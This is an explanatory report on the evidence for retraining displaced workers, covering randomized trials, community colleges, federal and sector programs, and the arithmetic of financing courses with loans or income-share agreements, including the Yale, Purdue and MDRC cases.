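The conflicting results for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could reflect something peculiar to that program. Other kinds of retraining have been modestly successful on average. The typical American job-training program raises earnings by about $1,000 a year, and displaced workers who enroll in community college gain slightly more. A few programs focused on a single industry have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. But their trainees are carefully selected, and most had low incomes to begin with, unlike experienced workers who have lost good jobs.

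### Fifty-six randomized trials

In August 2026, Anthropic published *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company. They pooled 56 American trials that assigned program places at random. Random assignment avoids the main problem in most TAA studies, because people with and without a place should differ only by chance.

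Among people offered a place, employment rose by two to three percentage points and average earnings rose by roughly $1,000 a year. The programs cost about $13,000 per person offered a place. The government recovered more than half of that through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programs roughly broke even overall.

Fain's summary for Work Shift, an education news site, gives slightly lower averages of about 2 points and $800 a year. The choice of years may explain the difference. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an automated news site's digest of the review, gives separate figures for programs that consist mainly of training. These programs raised employment by 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five. The extra earnings over a lifetime were worth $14,146 after discounting later earnings,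 barely more than the average cost.

These figures cover everyone who got an offer, including people who never started the course. Some people without an offer also trained elsewhere. Suppose 80 percent of those with an offer train, compared with 30 percent of those without one. The offer then adds only 50 trainees per 100 offers. If training causes the whole $1,000 difference, each extra trainee gains $2,000 on average.

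Even so, the effect on unemployment would be small. If all 1.1 million long-tenure workers who lose their jobs in an average year received an offer, a gain of 2.5 percentage points would put 27,500 more of them in work. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that the effects of current programs "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate."

Anthropic has an interest in the subject because its products may displace workers, and its Claude Opus model extracted the review's data from the studies. But a finding that retraining works well would have suited the company better. The average is also consistent with *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a review of 40 programs for unemployed workers, in which training raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points.

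It is less clear how well the average applies to displaced workers. The trainees were mostly young or poor and typically spent six months preparing for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. Someone with 20 years in an insurance claims department has more experience to offer an employer but gives up more pay by spending six months in class. The review also left out apprenticeships and community colleges.

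### Community college after a layoff

Colleges provide most of the job training in the United States. In *Workforce Development in the US*, Holzer (2025) estimates that about 8 million people a year enroll in college programs that prepare them for work. In *Further Education During Unemployment*, Leung and Pei (2023) report that nearly 88,000 people in Ohio enrolled in public colleges and technical centers after a layoff, while 27,000 retrained through the main federal program.

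The workers most like a mid-career employee displaced by AI are a group in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s after years with one employer. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied them after measuring the large earnings losses in Pennsylvania. In the Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, they ask whether retraining can make up for lower pay in the next job.

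Leung and Pei estimated that enrolling in community college raised workers' earnings by 6 to 8 percent. The average student took less than a year's worth of courses, and the estimated gain from a full-time year was 9 to 13 percent. These estimates vary with the statistical model.

A gain of that size restores only part of a displaced worker's lost pay. If a worker's pay falls from $40,000 to $30,000, a 7 percent gain adds $2,100 a year, about a fifth of the loss.

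The Ohio evidence is more recent and covers many more people. Leung and Pei examined 1.9 million unemployment claims from 2004 to 2011, about 72,000 of them from people who enrolled in a community college or technical center within two years. They paired each student with someone of the same sex who had lost a job in the same quarter and had a similar earnings history, but did not enroll during that time. Matching on past earnings helps account for ability and motivation, because able and motivated people usually earned more before the layoff as well.

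The students earned less than their matches for the first two years. In the third and fourth years, they earned $348 more per quarter, or about $1,400 a year, a gain of 6 percent. Leung and Pei could follow some of the earliest students for ten years and found that their advantage grew to 13 percent. Hyman found the opposite for TAA, where the gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

The Ohio estimate may be too low. Workers who expect their old employer to rehire them have little reason to enroll, but they look the same in the records as workers with no prospects. Leung and Pei also left people who enrolled later out of the comparison group. Those people tended to have worse prospects, so leaving them out made the group harder to outperform.

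However, matching cannot prove that the students would have earned the same as their matches without college. Some may have been more determined than their past earnings suggest. The students were also younger than other claimants, had spent less time in their old jobs and had earned less, so the result may not hold for a 50-year-old who has spent many years in the same job.

### What the students studied

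Most of the Ohio gain came from people who trained and then moved to a new industry, especially health care. Other research on community colleges also finds benefits from health courses. Associate degrees in general raise earnings by about 18 to 26 percent compared with having no degree, but results for shorter credentials are mixed.

Only 26 percent of the Ohio students earned any credential within four years, and about 40 percent of those credentials were associate degrees, so roughly one student in ten earned an associate degree. The average gain therefore covers a few people who finished a degree and many who took some courses and left.

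Holzer thinks open admission probably contributes to low completion rates. Most community colleges accept anyone with a high school diploma, including people who are not ready for college work. The colleges also offer little career advice, and many students begin an academic degree, then switch to job training or drop out.

In their Hamilton Project paper, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan argue that public policy fails to support longer courses with high returns. They recommend performance standards for students and colleges. They also want community colleges to have more capacity in hard times, when more people want to enroll.

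The timing of a course also matters. Ohio workers who enrolled during the Great Recession gained more than those who enrolled at other times, and they looked for jobs as the labor market was recovering. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues find that the gains from federal job training come mainly from recent years, when employers had the most trouble finding workers. Both results suggest that the job market matters more when a course ends than when it starts. That would also help explain the poor results in the government's TAA evaluation, in which many trainees finished during a recession.

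### Federal programs for dislocated workers

The main federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), sets aside money for "dislocated workers," its term for displaced workers. So did the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which it replaced in 2014. The results for this group have been poor. Leung and Pei cite four evaluations of WIA, some randomized and some matched, in which the effect of training on dislocated workers ranged from zero to a lasting loss.

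One possible reason is that people can find training without the program. In a national randomized trial, 43 percent of people with access to all of WIA's services took training, but only 31 percent received WIA money for it. If people without access to WIA training also paid for courses in other ways, the trial would show a small effect even if the courses were useful.

Another reason is time away from work. In an earlier version of their Ohio study, Leung and Pei (2020) found that WIA trainees gained 4 percent after three to four years, compared with 7 percent for all students. The main cause of the difference was the WIA trainees' longer lock-in period.

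Some much higher estimates of WIA's benefits probably describe people other than dislocated workers. The Nation's *When Workplace Training Programs Actually Hinder Workers* cites a 12-state study by Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues, which found that the program raised women's earnings by nearly $2,400 a year and men's by about $1,700. But Heinrich also co-wrote one of the four evaluations that found no benefit for dislocated workers. The higher figures therefore seem to come from WIA's separate program for adults, many of whom have low incomes. Those adults give up less in wages while they train, because the jobs they could get without training pay less.

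*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) uses more than 23 million participation records from the federal WIOA programs and finds that only about 5 percent of participants retrained. Many of the others got lighter help, such as job search assistance. The paper finds no evidence that the programs led to widespread upskilling or made workers more resilient to automation.

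Employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships, had the best results in those records. Selection may explain part of this, because employers choose their apprentices before the training starts. Apprenticeships can grow quickly with enough public money. Work Shift reports that France more than doubled the number of apprentices in five years, to 1 million, by paying a large subsidy for each one. Some of that money may have paid for training that employers would have provided anyway. Employers who are laying people off are also unlikely to take on apprentices.

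Evidence from Denmark is more encouraging about classroom training. The Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back* reports that the training helps these jobseekers return to employment. The foundation links this finding to a study comparing jobseekers who were assigned almost at random to different caseworkers. Hyman used the assignment of TAA investigators in much the same way. But the United States spends much less on training than most rich countries, so an American worker in a similar course might get less support and benefit less.

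### Sector programs

Sector programs, which train people for one industry with employers' help, have produced the largest gains in randomized trials. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reexamined four trials that covered eight programs and 6,465 people.

The programs are quite different. Per Scholas, in New York City, trains low-income adults for information technology jobs in 15 weeks. Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 and gives them six months of classes, followed by a six-month internship, often at a large corporation. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through one to three years of community college, mainly for health care jobs. WorkAdvance tested the same model at four organizations, including Per Scholas.

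In the second year after the lottery, people offered a place in WorkAdvance earned 14 percent more than people without one. The gain was 39 percent for Year Up and 29 percent in an earlier trial of three programs.

These gains also lasted, whereas gains from older training programs had tended to fade. Year Up's gain was still 34 percent in the fifth year, and WorkAdvance's was 11 percent in the fifth and sixth years. Project QUEST's evaluators still found a substantial gain after 11 years.

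The Stochastic Parrot reports a lifetime gain of $60,319 for the sector programs in Roodman and Massenkoff's review, more than four times the figure for ordinary training. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* also describes such programs as cost-effective over time.

### Why their gains are larger

Screening is one explanation. WorkAdvance applicants had to meet requirements such as passing a drug test or reading at a set grade level, and attend interviews and other sessions before enrolling. Those sessions probably discouraged less motivated people. Per Scholas and three other programs accept only about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot.

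The evaluators held each lottery after the screening, so both the applicants who won a place and those who did not had passed it. Picking good applicants therefore does not by itself explain the measured gains. Screening could still increase the gain if the people who pass learn more from the course, or if employers trust a program that recommends only strong candidates. The trials included only applicants who passed, so they did not measure what the same course would do for those who failed.

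Links with employers also help programs choose which skills to teach. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, designs courses of two to eight weeks when particular employers request them. By contrast, the medical assistant class for textile workers in Harlingen, Texas, trained far more people than local employers needed.

Placement then gets graduates into the industry. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in its target industries two years later. Most of the extra earnings came from better-paid jobs. J-PAL (2022), a research center that specializes in randomized trials, also emphasizes this result. In Ohio, by contrast, most of the gain from college came from being more likely to have a job.

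Participants also gain skills that other employers recognize. Companies have less reason to pay for such skills themselves, because a worker can take them to a competitor. In the WorkAdvance trial, Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant credential from 8 to 54 percent. The gap was smaller at Project QUEST, where 68 percent of people with a place in the program earned a health care certificate, compared with 42 percent of those without a place. Because people without a place often train elsewhere, the trials understate the gain over no training.

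It is hard to say which of these features matters most. Two of the WorkAdvance organizations began by placing many people in jobs quickly and later moved toward training people first. Katz and colleagues see the results as suggestive evidence that the training itself is important. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a think tank, concludes that there is too little information to judge which parts work and why.

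Another explanation, from Katz and colleagues, is that the programs help partly by getting people into well-paid industries that had been hard for them to enter. More than three-quarters of the participants were Black or Hispanic, few had college degrees, and most were out of work when they enrolled. People who lose good jobs to AI would gain less from this kind of help, because a laid-off accountant, for example, has already worked in a well-paid field. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sector programs are not for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their old incomes.

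### Attempts to copy them

Attempts to copy the best sector programs have often failed, according to Anthropic's summary. The Stochastic Parrot mentions an effort to copy one program, CET, that failed at all 14 sites.

The WorkAdvance model can work in a new program, but it does not guarantee higher earnings. St. Nick's Alliance had offered vocational training in New York for ten years, yet its version had little effect on earnings. Two other organizations, in Tulsa and northeast Ohio, built essentially new programs and raised earnings. Per Scholas also raised earnings twice, by 35 percent for people who joined around 2004 and by 26 percent for those who joined around 2012, after it had broadened its courses.

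Experience may explain some of the difference. Roodman and Massenkoff note that building relationships with employers and learning to track local demand for skills can take years. A city that starts a program after a wave of layoffs would not have those years. Local conditions matter too. *What Works at Scale?* (2019), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, warns that a program that succeeded in one place and period may not succeed in another, or with many more people.

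The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) suggests that programs such as Year Up could grow widely. It recommends stable, flexible funding and copying the original model faithfully, but it also says that serving thousands more people will require changes, such as shorter routes to a job. A shorter Year Up might work just as well, but the existing trials tested the year-long version.

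Expansion could also weaken the screening. If a program accepts 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants, then to help the other 8,000 it would have to accept people it now considers unlikely to finish or find work. The program would also need many more job vacancies to fill, and the Roosevelt Institute notes that most sector programs prepare people for a narrow set of jobs.

Roodman and Massenkoff nevertheless recommend that governments and other funders start now by rapidly expanding one leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results. A trial with mid-career displaced workers would also show whether the large gains extend beyond people with low incomes.

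### Gains and costs compared

The table shows the main results. The figures for the 56 trials and the sector programs are averages for people offered a place, while those for Washington and Ohio cover people who enrolled. The percentage gains for sector programs are also relative to low pay. A 30 percent gain adds $6,000 to a salary of $20,000, but there is no evidence that the same program would add $21,000 to a salary of $70,000.

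| Program | Trainees | Yearly earnings gain | Length or cost | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 56 US trials | Mostly young or low-income jobseekers | $800 to $1,000 | About six months and $13,000 | Employment gain shrank after the second year |
| Washington community colleges | Long-tenure displaced workers | 6 to 8 percent | Less than a year of courses on average | — |
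| Ohio colleges and technical centers | People claiming unemployment benefits | About $1,400, or 6 percent, in years three and four | 4.5 terms on average; tuition of about $6,400 a year in 2010 | Ten years or more for early students, rising to 13 percent |
| WIA training | Dislocated workers | None, or a loss | Varied | No gain |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults | 14 percent in year two | Two to 32 weeks of skills training | 11 percent in years five and six |
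| Per Scholas | Low-income adults | 26 to 35 percent in year two | 15 weeks in the later trial | At least two years |
| Year Up | Ages 18 to 24 | 39 percent in year two | One year | 34 percent in year five |
| Project QUEST | Low-income adults, mostly Hispanic women | Still substantial in year 11 | One to three years | At least 11 years |

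## Whether the earnings gain can cover the repayments

At current interest rates, the earnings gain from the average American job-training program is too small to repay a loan for the program's cost. The gain is about $1,000 a year and the cost about $13,000, both per person offered a place. A $13,000 loan at 8 percent adds $1,040 of interest in its first year, so a trainee who put the whole gain toward repayment would still fall further into debt. If a course raises pay by $4,000 a year, the trainee can repay the same loan out of the gain, as long as the gain lasts. Income-share agreements (ISAs) and income-contingent loans protect people who end up with low pay, but they charge trainees according to what they earn, whether or not the course raised their pay.

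### Repaying $13,000

The yearly payment on a loan with equal payments is

*A* = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

where *P* is the amount borrowed, *r* the yearly interest rate and *n* the number of years. For $13,000 at 8 percent over ten years, *A* is about $1,937.

The 8 percent is close to what the federal government charges on student loans. Federal Student Aid's *Interest Rates for Federal Direct Loans* (2026) lists 6.52 percent for undergraduates, 8.07 percent for graduate students, and 9.07 percent for PLUS loans, which go to parents and graduate students. Each rate is the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, 4.468 percent at the May auction, plus a margin set by law. Most short courses do not qualify for these loans, and a private lender would probably charge more to someone who has just lost a job. Holzer and Socolow think many workers who pay for such courses themselves run up high-interest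 credit card debt.

The last two columns below show how long the debt would last if the trainee put the whole gain toward it every year.

| Interest rate | First year's interest | Yearly payment over ten years | Years to clear with a $1,000 gain | Years to clear with a $4,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,300 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 5% | $650 | $1,684 | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| 6.52% | $848 | $1,810 | 30 | 3.8 |
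| 8% | $1,040 | $1,937 | Never | 3.9 |
| 9.07% | $1,179 | $2,032 | Never | 4.0 |

A trainee who earns an extra $1,000 a year could never repay a $13,000 debt from that gain at an interest rate above about 7.7 percent, because the interest would exceed $1,000 a year. At 8 percent, a trainee who paid $1,000 a year for ten years would still owe about $13,580.

Charging no interest lowers the repayments, but over ten years they would still come to $300 a year more than the course adds to earnings. If the government borrows at 4.468 percent, it would also be giving the trainee a hidden grant of about $2,700 in forgone interest, even if the trainee repays the loan in full.

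### How large the gain has to be

A course has to raise a $40,000 wage by 4.8 percent to cover repayments of $1,937 a year. With a five-year loan, the repayments are $3,256 a year and the required increase is 8.1 percent.

Many kinds of training seem to do better than that. Holzer and Socolow put the average gain at about 10 percent for people who complete a certificate and 20 percent for those who complete a two-year vocational degree. Unemployed workers in community college programs gain 7 to 15 percent, and the best sector programs add 30 percent or more. Gains at for-profit colleges are lower. A 10 percent gain on $40,000 is the $4,000 in the table. With a ten-year loan at 8 percent, a worker would keep about $2,060 of that gain each year during repayment and all of it afterward.

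These percentages make a borrower's prospects look better than they are. The figures for certificates and degrees apply to people who finish, but those who drop out still owe the money. And for someone earning a low wage of $20,000, a 10 percent gain is only $2,000, which barely covers the ten-year payment.

### When the gain fades

So far the gain has been permanent. Suppose instead that it starts at *g* dollars a year and shrinks by a fraction *d* every year, so that the second year's gain is *g*(1 − *d*). Discounted at the loan's interest rate and added up over a long career, the gain is worth

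*g* / (*r* + *d*)

today. Fading has the same effect on the sum as a higher interest rate. A $4,000 gain that never fades is worth $50,000 at 8 percent. If it fades by 10 percent a year it is worth about $22,200, and if it fades by 20 percent, about $14,300. At roughly 23 percent a year it no longer covers a $13,000 course. A gain fading that fast halves in less than three years.

The benefits of some training may fade at about this rate. The Stochastic Parrot's figures for programs that consist mainly of training imply that the effect on employment shrank by about 22 percent a year after year two, if we treat the average for years three to five as the figure for year four. But earnings must have held up better than employment, because even with no discounting, a $1,000 gain that shrank by 22 percent a year would add up to only about $4,500, less than a third of the lifetime gain reported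 for the same programs.

The gains from sector programs fade much more slowly. Year Up's gain shrank by about 4.5 percent a year between years two and five, and WorkAdvance's by about 7 percent a year. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*. They used tax records to estimate the effects of training programs and found the largest gains where more participants got jobs in the industry they had trained for. Those gains persisted even after people left their first job. A lender worried about fading gains could therefore learn a lot from how many of a course's graduates get jobs in the field they trained for.

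A gain that fades also creates a timing problem. Suppose a $4,000 gain falls by $400 every year and is gone after ten, roughly the pattern Hyman found for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Discounted at 8 percent, it is worth about $16,450, more than the course cost. But by year seven the gain has fallen to $1,600, less than the $1,937 loan payment, and by year ten it is $400. The gain covers the later payments only if the borrower saves some of it in the early years, which is hard for someone who has recently been out of work.

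### Lost pay and taxes

Retraining costs the trainee lost income as well as tuition. TAA trainees gave up about $10,000 of income while enrolled. The earnings gain from a course has to cover both, whether the trainee borrows the money or draws on savings.

The trainee pays tax on the extra earnings, which reduces the gain, but also avoids tax on the pay lost during the course. At a tax rate of 20 percent, the lost $10,000 therefore costs the trainee $8,000. The table applies these adjustments one at a time to a $4,000 gain, again at 8 percent.

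| What counts | Cost to recover | Yearly gain | Years to recover it | Fastest fading that still breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition only | $13,000 | $4,000 | 3.9 | 23% a year |
| Tuition and lost pay | $23,000 | $4,000 | 8.0 | 9% a year |
| Tuition and lost pay, after tax | $21,000 | $3,200 | 9.7 | 7% a year |

With everything counted, an earnings gain that fades like Year Up's still pays for the course, but one that fades like WorkAdvance's is near the break-even point. A worker who retrains at 52 and retires at 65 gets only about three years of net benefit, even if the gain never fades.

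Tax also helps explain how a program can be worthwhile for the country but a bad deal for a borrower. The programs in Anthropic's review roughly broke even overall, but the government's share of the benefits was more than half the cost, or at least $6,500. Programs that are mainly training produce a lifetime gain worth about $14,000, of which participants would keep less than $7,700. A trainee who had borrowed the full $13,000 cost would lose more than $5,000, while the government would collect its share without having paid for the training. This is only a rough estimate because the figures for the lifetime gain and the government's share cover slightly different sets of programs.

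Borrowers whose loans are forgiven face another tax. Holzer and Socolow note that forgiven balances, including those on outcomes-based loans, count as taxable income again from 2026. A borrower in the 12 percent bracket with $8,000 forgiven would owe $960 in tax. Most borrowers who get forgiveness are people whose earnings stayed low.

### Payments follow income, not the gain

A threshold that ignores what trainees would have earned anyway can charge the wrong people.

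The three workers below are illustrations. Each financed a $13,000 course with an ISA and owes 9 percent of all earnings once those earnings reach $45,000.

| Worker | Old pay | New pay without the course | New pay with the course | Yearly gain | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adjuster | $65,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $1,000 | $4,320 |
| Programmer | $130,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $8,100 |
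| Cashier | $30,000 | $28,000 | $38,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The claims adjuster has lost $17,000 a year in pay and owes $4,320 a year for a course that added $1,000 a year to earnings. Payments capped at 1.3 times tuition, or $16,900, would last almost four years. The adjuster would then need about 13 more years of the $1,000 gain to break even, ignoring interest. The cashier pays nothing despite gaining the most, and the programmer pays the most for a course that did not raise their pay.

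The funder loses the whole $13,000 on the course that helps most, yet collects the full $16,900 in about two years on the one that helps least. The cashier's case is probably common. Holzer and Socolow observe that disadvantaged workers often start from $15,000 to $30,000 a year, so relatively few may reach a threshold of $40,000 to $50,000. Even a 30 percent gain on $30,000 brings a person only to $39,000. Displaced workers with good previous jobs are more likely to pass the threshold, but many of them would have passed it without retraining.

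Under a contract of this kind, the course has to raise pay by about 10 percent for the trainee to break even in a year when payments are due. A trainee who would earn *w₀* without the course needs to earn at least *w₀* / 0.91 to have *w₀* left after paying 9 percent. An average certificate raises pay by about 10 percent, so the trainee would just break even, with no net gain until the payments ended.

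Some of the income on which trainees make payments may be recovery from the layoff. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* finds that successful outcomes in the federal workforce programs came mostly from higher wages, and suggests that the increases may reflect people catching up after an unusually bad period.

An ISA also does not protect the trainee if the earnings gain disappears because similar workers who did not take the course catch up. The trainee's pay has not fallen, so the payments continue.

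### The jump at the threshold

Under the terms that Azurdia and colleagues list for the schools in the MDRC study, a trainee's payments jump when their income reaches the threshold, by $3,600 a year at the clinical research school, $4,050 at the information technology school and $4,750 at the software school. At the information technology school, a course that raises someone's pay from $42,000 to $46,000 leaves that person $140 a year worse off while payments last.

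The diesel school's fixed payments split the jump in repayments into two steps. A graduate without the set of tools starts paying $1,800 a year when earnings reach $30,000, and another $1,560 a year when they reach $40,000. Each step is easier to absorb than a single jump, but the first applies to people with very low wages.

If the 9 percent applied only to earnings above the threshold, there would be no jump, and the claims adjuster would owe $270 a year. At that rate, the funder would need 48 years to recover its $13,000. It could raise the percentage, lower the threshold or accept the loss, so the large jump results partly from keeping the percentage low.

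### Tying payments to the old wage

The threshold could instead depend on each worker's old wage. If payments began only above that wage, the claims adjuster would owe nothing until earning more than $65,000, and the programmer until earning more than $130,000. The rule would be easy to apply because tax or payroll records would show the old wage.

A repayment threshold set at the worker's old wage would also collect very little. TAA participants who found work started at 83 percent of their old wage on average, so most would have begun well below the threshold. Some people would pay nothing for courses that had helped them a lot. Suppose a machinist who used to earn $65,000 could find only a $40,000 job, and a course raises that to $55,000. The machinist would owe nothing, despite gaining $15,000 a year from the course, because the new salary is still below the old one.

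A fund could set the threshold at 75 percent of the old wage, which would be $48,750 for both the adjuster and the machinist. The adjuster would still pay nothing. The machinist would earn $6,250 more than the threshold, and the fund would need 31 percent of that amount to collect $1,937 a year. A fund with this rule would have reason to prefer applicants with low previous wages, because they would pass their thresholds sooner. Well-paid office workers might then find it hard to get financing.

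Friedman's threshold, the pay that people could expect without the training, comes closest to charging for the gain. A fund using it could not profit from a poor course by enrolling people who would have earned well anyway. But 9 percent of a $4,000 gain is only $360 a year. To collect $1,937 a year, the fund would have to take 48 percent of that gain, or 194 percent of a $1,000 gain.

Estimates of what people would have earned without training are improving, at least for groups. Harvard economist Raj Chetty and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on tax records covering 327 million American adults and used it to predict what 105,216 people in training programs would have earned without them. The results closely matched those of the 37 available randomized trials, with a typical error about the same size as the trials' own. Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods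 to invest in training programs.

A fund could use such predictions to set a threshold for, say, all laid-off bookkeepers in Ohio. Billing an individual based on a prediction would be riskier, because the comparison with trials shows only that the method works for a program's average effect, and two bookkeepers with identical tax records may have very different prospects.

### What the averages hide

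Because the $1,000 average includes people who never start a course, the gain per trainee could be $2,000 a year, as in the earlier example. But the cost per trainee is also higher than the cost per offer. If 80 percent of people with an offer trained, and the program spent its entire $13,000 per offer on them, each trainee cost $16,250. At 8 percent interest, a $2,000 gain would eventually repay that debt, but it would take about 14 years, or 22 if the trainee paid 20 percent of the gain in tax, which is a long time to pay for a six-month course.

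Individual gains also differ widely from the average. Suppose 20 of 100 trainees gain $5,000 a year and the other 80 gain nothing, so the average is again $1,000. Each of the 20 could pay off $13,000 at 8 percent in about three years. A loan is a good investment for them, and a policy that prevented them from borrowing would do harm. They might include applicants with a job offer that depends on a certificate, or people accepted by a sector program with a strong record.

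For most people the gain is harder to predict. Chetty and colleagues found that the effect of a single program varies substantially by location and from year to year, so a program's good results in Dallas in 2019 are weak evidence of how it will do in Cleveland in 2027. Randomized trials have covered less than 1 percent of the roughly 5,000 job-training programs in the United States. Holzer and Socolow also raise the possibility that easier credit could lower returns by bringing in people who are less likely to finish.

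Pooling the risk through an ISA does not make the earnings gain large enough to cover the repayments. It could spare the 80 trainees who gained nothing, but the 20 successful ones would have to cover all 100 courses, which cost $1.3 million. At 8 percent, the first year's interest alone is $104,000, more than the $100,000 a year that the 20 gain together.

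## How income-share agreements were repaid

Many trainees do not pay what they owe, though the calculations so far assume that they do. Holzer and Socolow know of only one formal evaluation of income-share agreements (ISAs) for job training, MDRC's study of four providers. In its final results, 37 percent of the people who owed payments were up to date. Repayment was much better where employers made the payments. Yale University had some of the same difficulties half a century earlier.

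### Yale's shared debt

Yale started its Tuition Postponement Option in 1971, with help from the economist James Tobin. In the first term 1,350 students, nearly a quarter of the university, borrowed $1 million between them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971). About 3,300 had joined by 1978, when the plan stopped taking new borrowers, the Yale Daily News reports.

Graduates paid 0.4 percent of their income for every $1,000 they had borrowed, according to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option*. Someone who had borrowed $5,000 paid 2 percent, or $400 a year on a salary of $20,000. Payments lasted 35 years or until the borrower's whole class had repaid its combined debt, whichever came first.

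That joint debt made each graduate's bill depend on what the others paid. If 100 classmates each borrowed $5,000 at 7 percent interest and all earned $20,000, they would pay $40,000 in the first year on a debt of $500,000. Interest would use up $35,000 of that, and the debt would fall by $5,000. If 20 of them stopped paying, the other 80 would pay only $32,000, which is less than the interest, and the debt would grow by $3,000. The 80 couldn't fix this by paying on time, and would have to wait for their salaries to rise or for Yale to step in.

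High interest rates and defaults hurt Yale's actual plan, as they do in this example. Classmates who kept paying had to cover the defaulters' share of the debt. Higher Education Strategy Associates notes that Yale also had trouble keeping in touch with graduates and persuading them to disclose their incomes. Friedman had warned of this problem in 1955.

In 1999 Yale partly bailed out the participants who had not defaulted, and most of them made their last payments in 2001. The university, which by then could easily afford it, took over the remaining debts, but few training funds could do the same.

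The Yale Daily News judged that the plan "failed miserably," but some participants disagreed. One wrote in RealClearEducation's *How Yale's 'Failed' Income Share Experiment Worked for Me* (2018) that it was quite beneficial despite its flaws. Bill Clinton, another participant, made income-based repayment a centerpiece of his 1992 presidential campaign. Both views can be right, since the plan helped students pay for Yale, but having to share losses turned many of them against it.

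When a trainee defaults on a modern income-share agreement, the funder takes the loss and other trainees owe nothing extra. If the fund uses repayments to finance new trainees, however, defaults reduce the number it can train.

### Purdue's agreements

Purdue University in Indiana ran Back a Boiler, the largest ISA program in American higher education, from 2016 to 2022. It offered an alternative to private loans and to Parent PLUS loans, which the federal government makes to students' parents. Payments began at an income of $20,000 and could last for ten years, and the total was capped at 2.31 times the amount financed.

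Purdue set different terms for different majors because it expected their graduates to earn different amounts. Chemical engineering students agreed to pay between 2.57 and 3.93 percent of their income, while sociology students agreed to pay between 4.52 and 5.42 percent. Critics worried that this would favor students in well-paid fields. *Promising New Insights From Purdue University's ISA Program* (Pollack, 2025) reports that total payments were fairly similar across majors.

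Pollack works for Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that supports ISAs, and bases his account on research by Kevin Mumford, an economist at Purdue. Mumford compared what students had paid by 2024 with what they would have paid on a Parent PLUS loan. Between 58 and 74 percent had paid less under the ISA, depending on whether he assumed they would have postponed some loan payments. These students saved an average of $2,100 to $2,500. Their starting salaries averaged about $55,000, which was $8,000 to $12,000 less than the average for students who had paid more. The agreements therefore shifted costs from lower earners to higher earners.

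The share of students who come out ahead will probably fall as their salaries, and therefore their payments, rise. The comparison also covers only the cost to students, and provides little evidence on how many missed payments or whether investors made money.

Mumford found that participating in an income-share agreement had no effect on grades but lowered starting salaries by $3,000 to $5,000. Graduates who owe a share of their income have slightly less reason to hold out for a higher salary, and without a fixed monthly bill they can more easily choose a job they like that pays less. At an income share of 4 percent, a salary that is $4,000 lower costs the funder only $160 a year. The loss would be much larger under a training agreement with a $45,000 threshold if the lower salary fell below the threshold and the graduate owed nothing.

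Purdue stopped issuing agreements in the fall of 2022, when Vemo, the company that administered them, left the market. Graduates still have to make payments on existing agreements. Some students had also complained about the cost and unclear terms, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Promise and Peril of Income-Share Agreements*. In the same article, Beth Akers of the American Enterprise Institute suggests this may be because students often worry more about what happens if things go wrong than about the total cost, so an agreement can feel safe when they sign it but expensive once they have a good job.

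### The MDRC evaluation

The short courses in the MDRC study are closer to what a displaced worker would use. By April 2023, 1,701 people had signed agreements financed by Social Finance's UP Fund, which calls its version of the model a Career Impact Bond. But most of these trainees were not experienced workers who had lost good jobs. Their average age was 29, and 41 percent of survey respondents had family incomes below $30,000. About one in four had recently eaten less because they could not afford enough food.

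Azurdia and colleagues published interim results in February 2024, using payment records from three of the four schools. The table covers people who had finished their training, or should have, at least a year earlier. "Up to date" means having no payment more than 30 days late, and it includes people formally allowed to pay nothing because their income was too low.

| Group | Had made at least one payment | Up to date |
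|---|---|---|
| All trainees responsible for their own payments | 48% | 38% |
| High school education or less | 53% | 32% |
| Vocational program or some college | 43% | 35% |
| Associate's degree or higher | 43% | 55% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 63% | 41% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 42% | 37% |
| Over 35 | 36% | 35% |
| Trainees whose employer had agreed to pay | 97% | 72% |

Trainees with degrees were less likely than those with no more than a high school education to have paid anything, but much more likely to be up to date. At least 12 percent of those with degrees must have been up to date without ever paying, presumably because they had reported a low income and the collecting company had excused them. In the less educated group, at least 21 percent had made a payment and then fallen behind. Trainees with degrees may therefore have stayed up to date partly because they were better at dealing with the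 paperwork.

Most of the diesel trainees had not gone beyond high school, while many of the software trainees had degrees, so the differences in the table may partly reflect which school trainees attended. Similarly, 21 percent of Black trainees were up to date on their payments, compared with 43 percent of white trainees, but the study did not adjust for income or employment, which may explain part of the gap. A fund that chose applicants by their predicted repayment could reject many of the people it was set up to help.

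Trainees over 35 repaid least often in this study, which is discouraging for a policy aimed at displaced workers. But a displaced 45-year-old with a long work history may differ considerably from these trainees.

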